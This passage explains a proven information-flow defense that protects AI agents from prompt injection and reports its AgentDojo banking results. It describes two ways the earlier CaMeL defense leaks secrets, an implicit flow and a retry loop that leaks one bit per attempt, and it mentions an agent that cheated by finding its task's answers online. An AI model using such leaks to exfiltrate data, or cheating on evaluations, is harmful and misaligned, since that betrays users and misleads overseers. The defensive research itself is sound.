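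Some results are labeled secret even though they reveal nothing. An account balance minus itself is always zero, for example, but the result would still be labeled secret. Schneider said a monitor must enforce this kind of stricter rule to prevent leaks.

The central theorem is a form of *noninterference*. If two runs of an agent differ only in their untrusted inputs, every trusted result has the same probability in both, apart from what can be inferred from whether a run finishes. The same guarantee holds for public results when only the secret inputs differ. The theorem is stated in probabilities because a language model's replies are partly random. It applies to every program in the language, including code that the model writes and executes as it goes, so the output space is correct by construction for this one property.

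Real agents need exceptions, since a user who wants to pay an invoice wants the agent to use the account number on it. Each exception is made with a command called `endorse`, which removes the untrusted label from a value, so a reviewer can find every exception in the program. A second theorem shows that these exceptions don't weaken the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

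Proofs are worth the effort here because information tracking is easy to get slightly wrong. Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL, an earlier defense. In the first, a program marks a customer as rich and changes the marker only if the customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker never changes, so CaMeL doesn't label it as secret and the program can email it to an attacker. In the second, CaMeL does not track an ordinary retry loop that runs outside the program. Each blocked attempt reveals one bit, and the loop can repeat until the attacker has the whole secret.

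Garby and colleagues tested an agent on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off, and turning those checks on cut CaMeL's score in half. So the guarantee didn't make the agent much less useful, at least in banking. The two successful attacks don't contradict the theorems, which guarantee only that information flows as the labels and exceptions allow.

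An agent can obey every label and still do its job badly, for example by misreading a trusted instruction and paying the right person ten times too much. For an AI agent doing research, the labels could still rule out one common way to cheat. If the hidden answers to a task are marked secret and a submission has to be public, the submission can't depend on them. To stop the agent that found the answers to its telecom task online, someone would have had to label that copy secret too. Treating the entire web as secret would be safer, but then the submission couldn't depend on anything the agent read there. And an answer that the model remembers from its training has no label.
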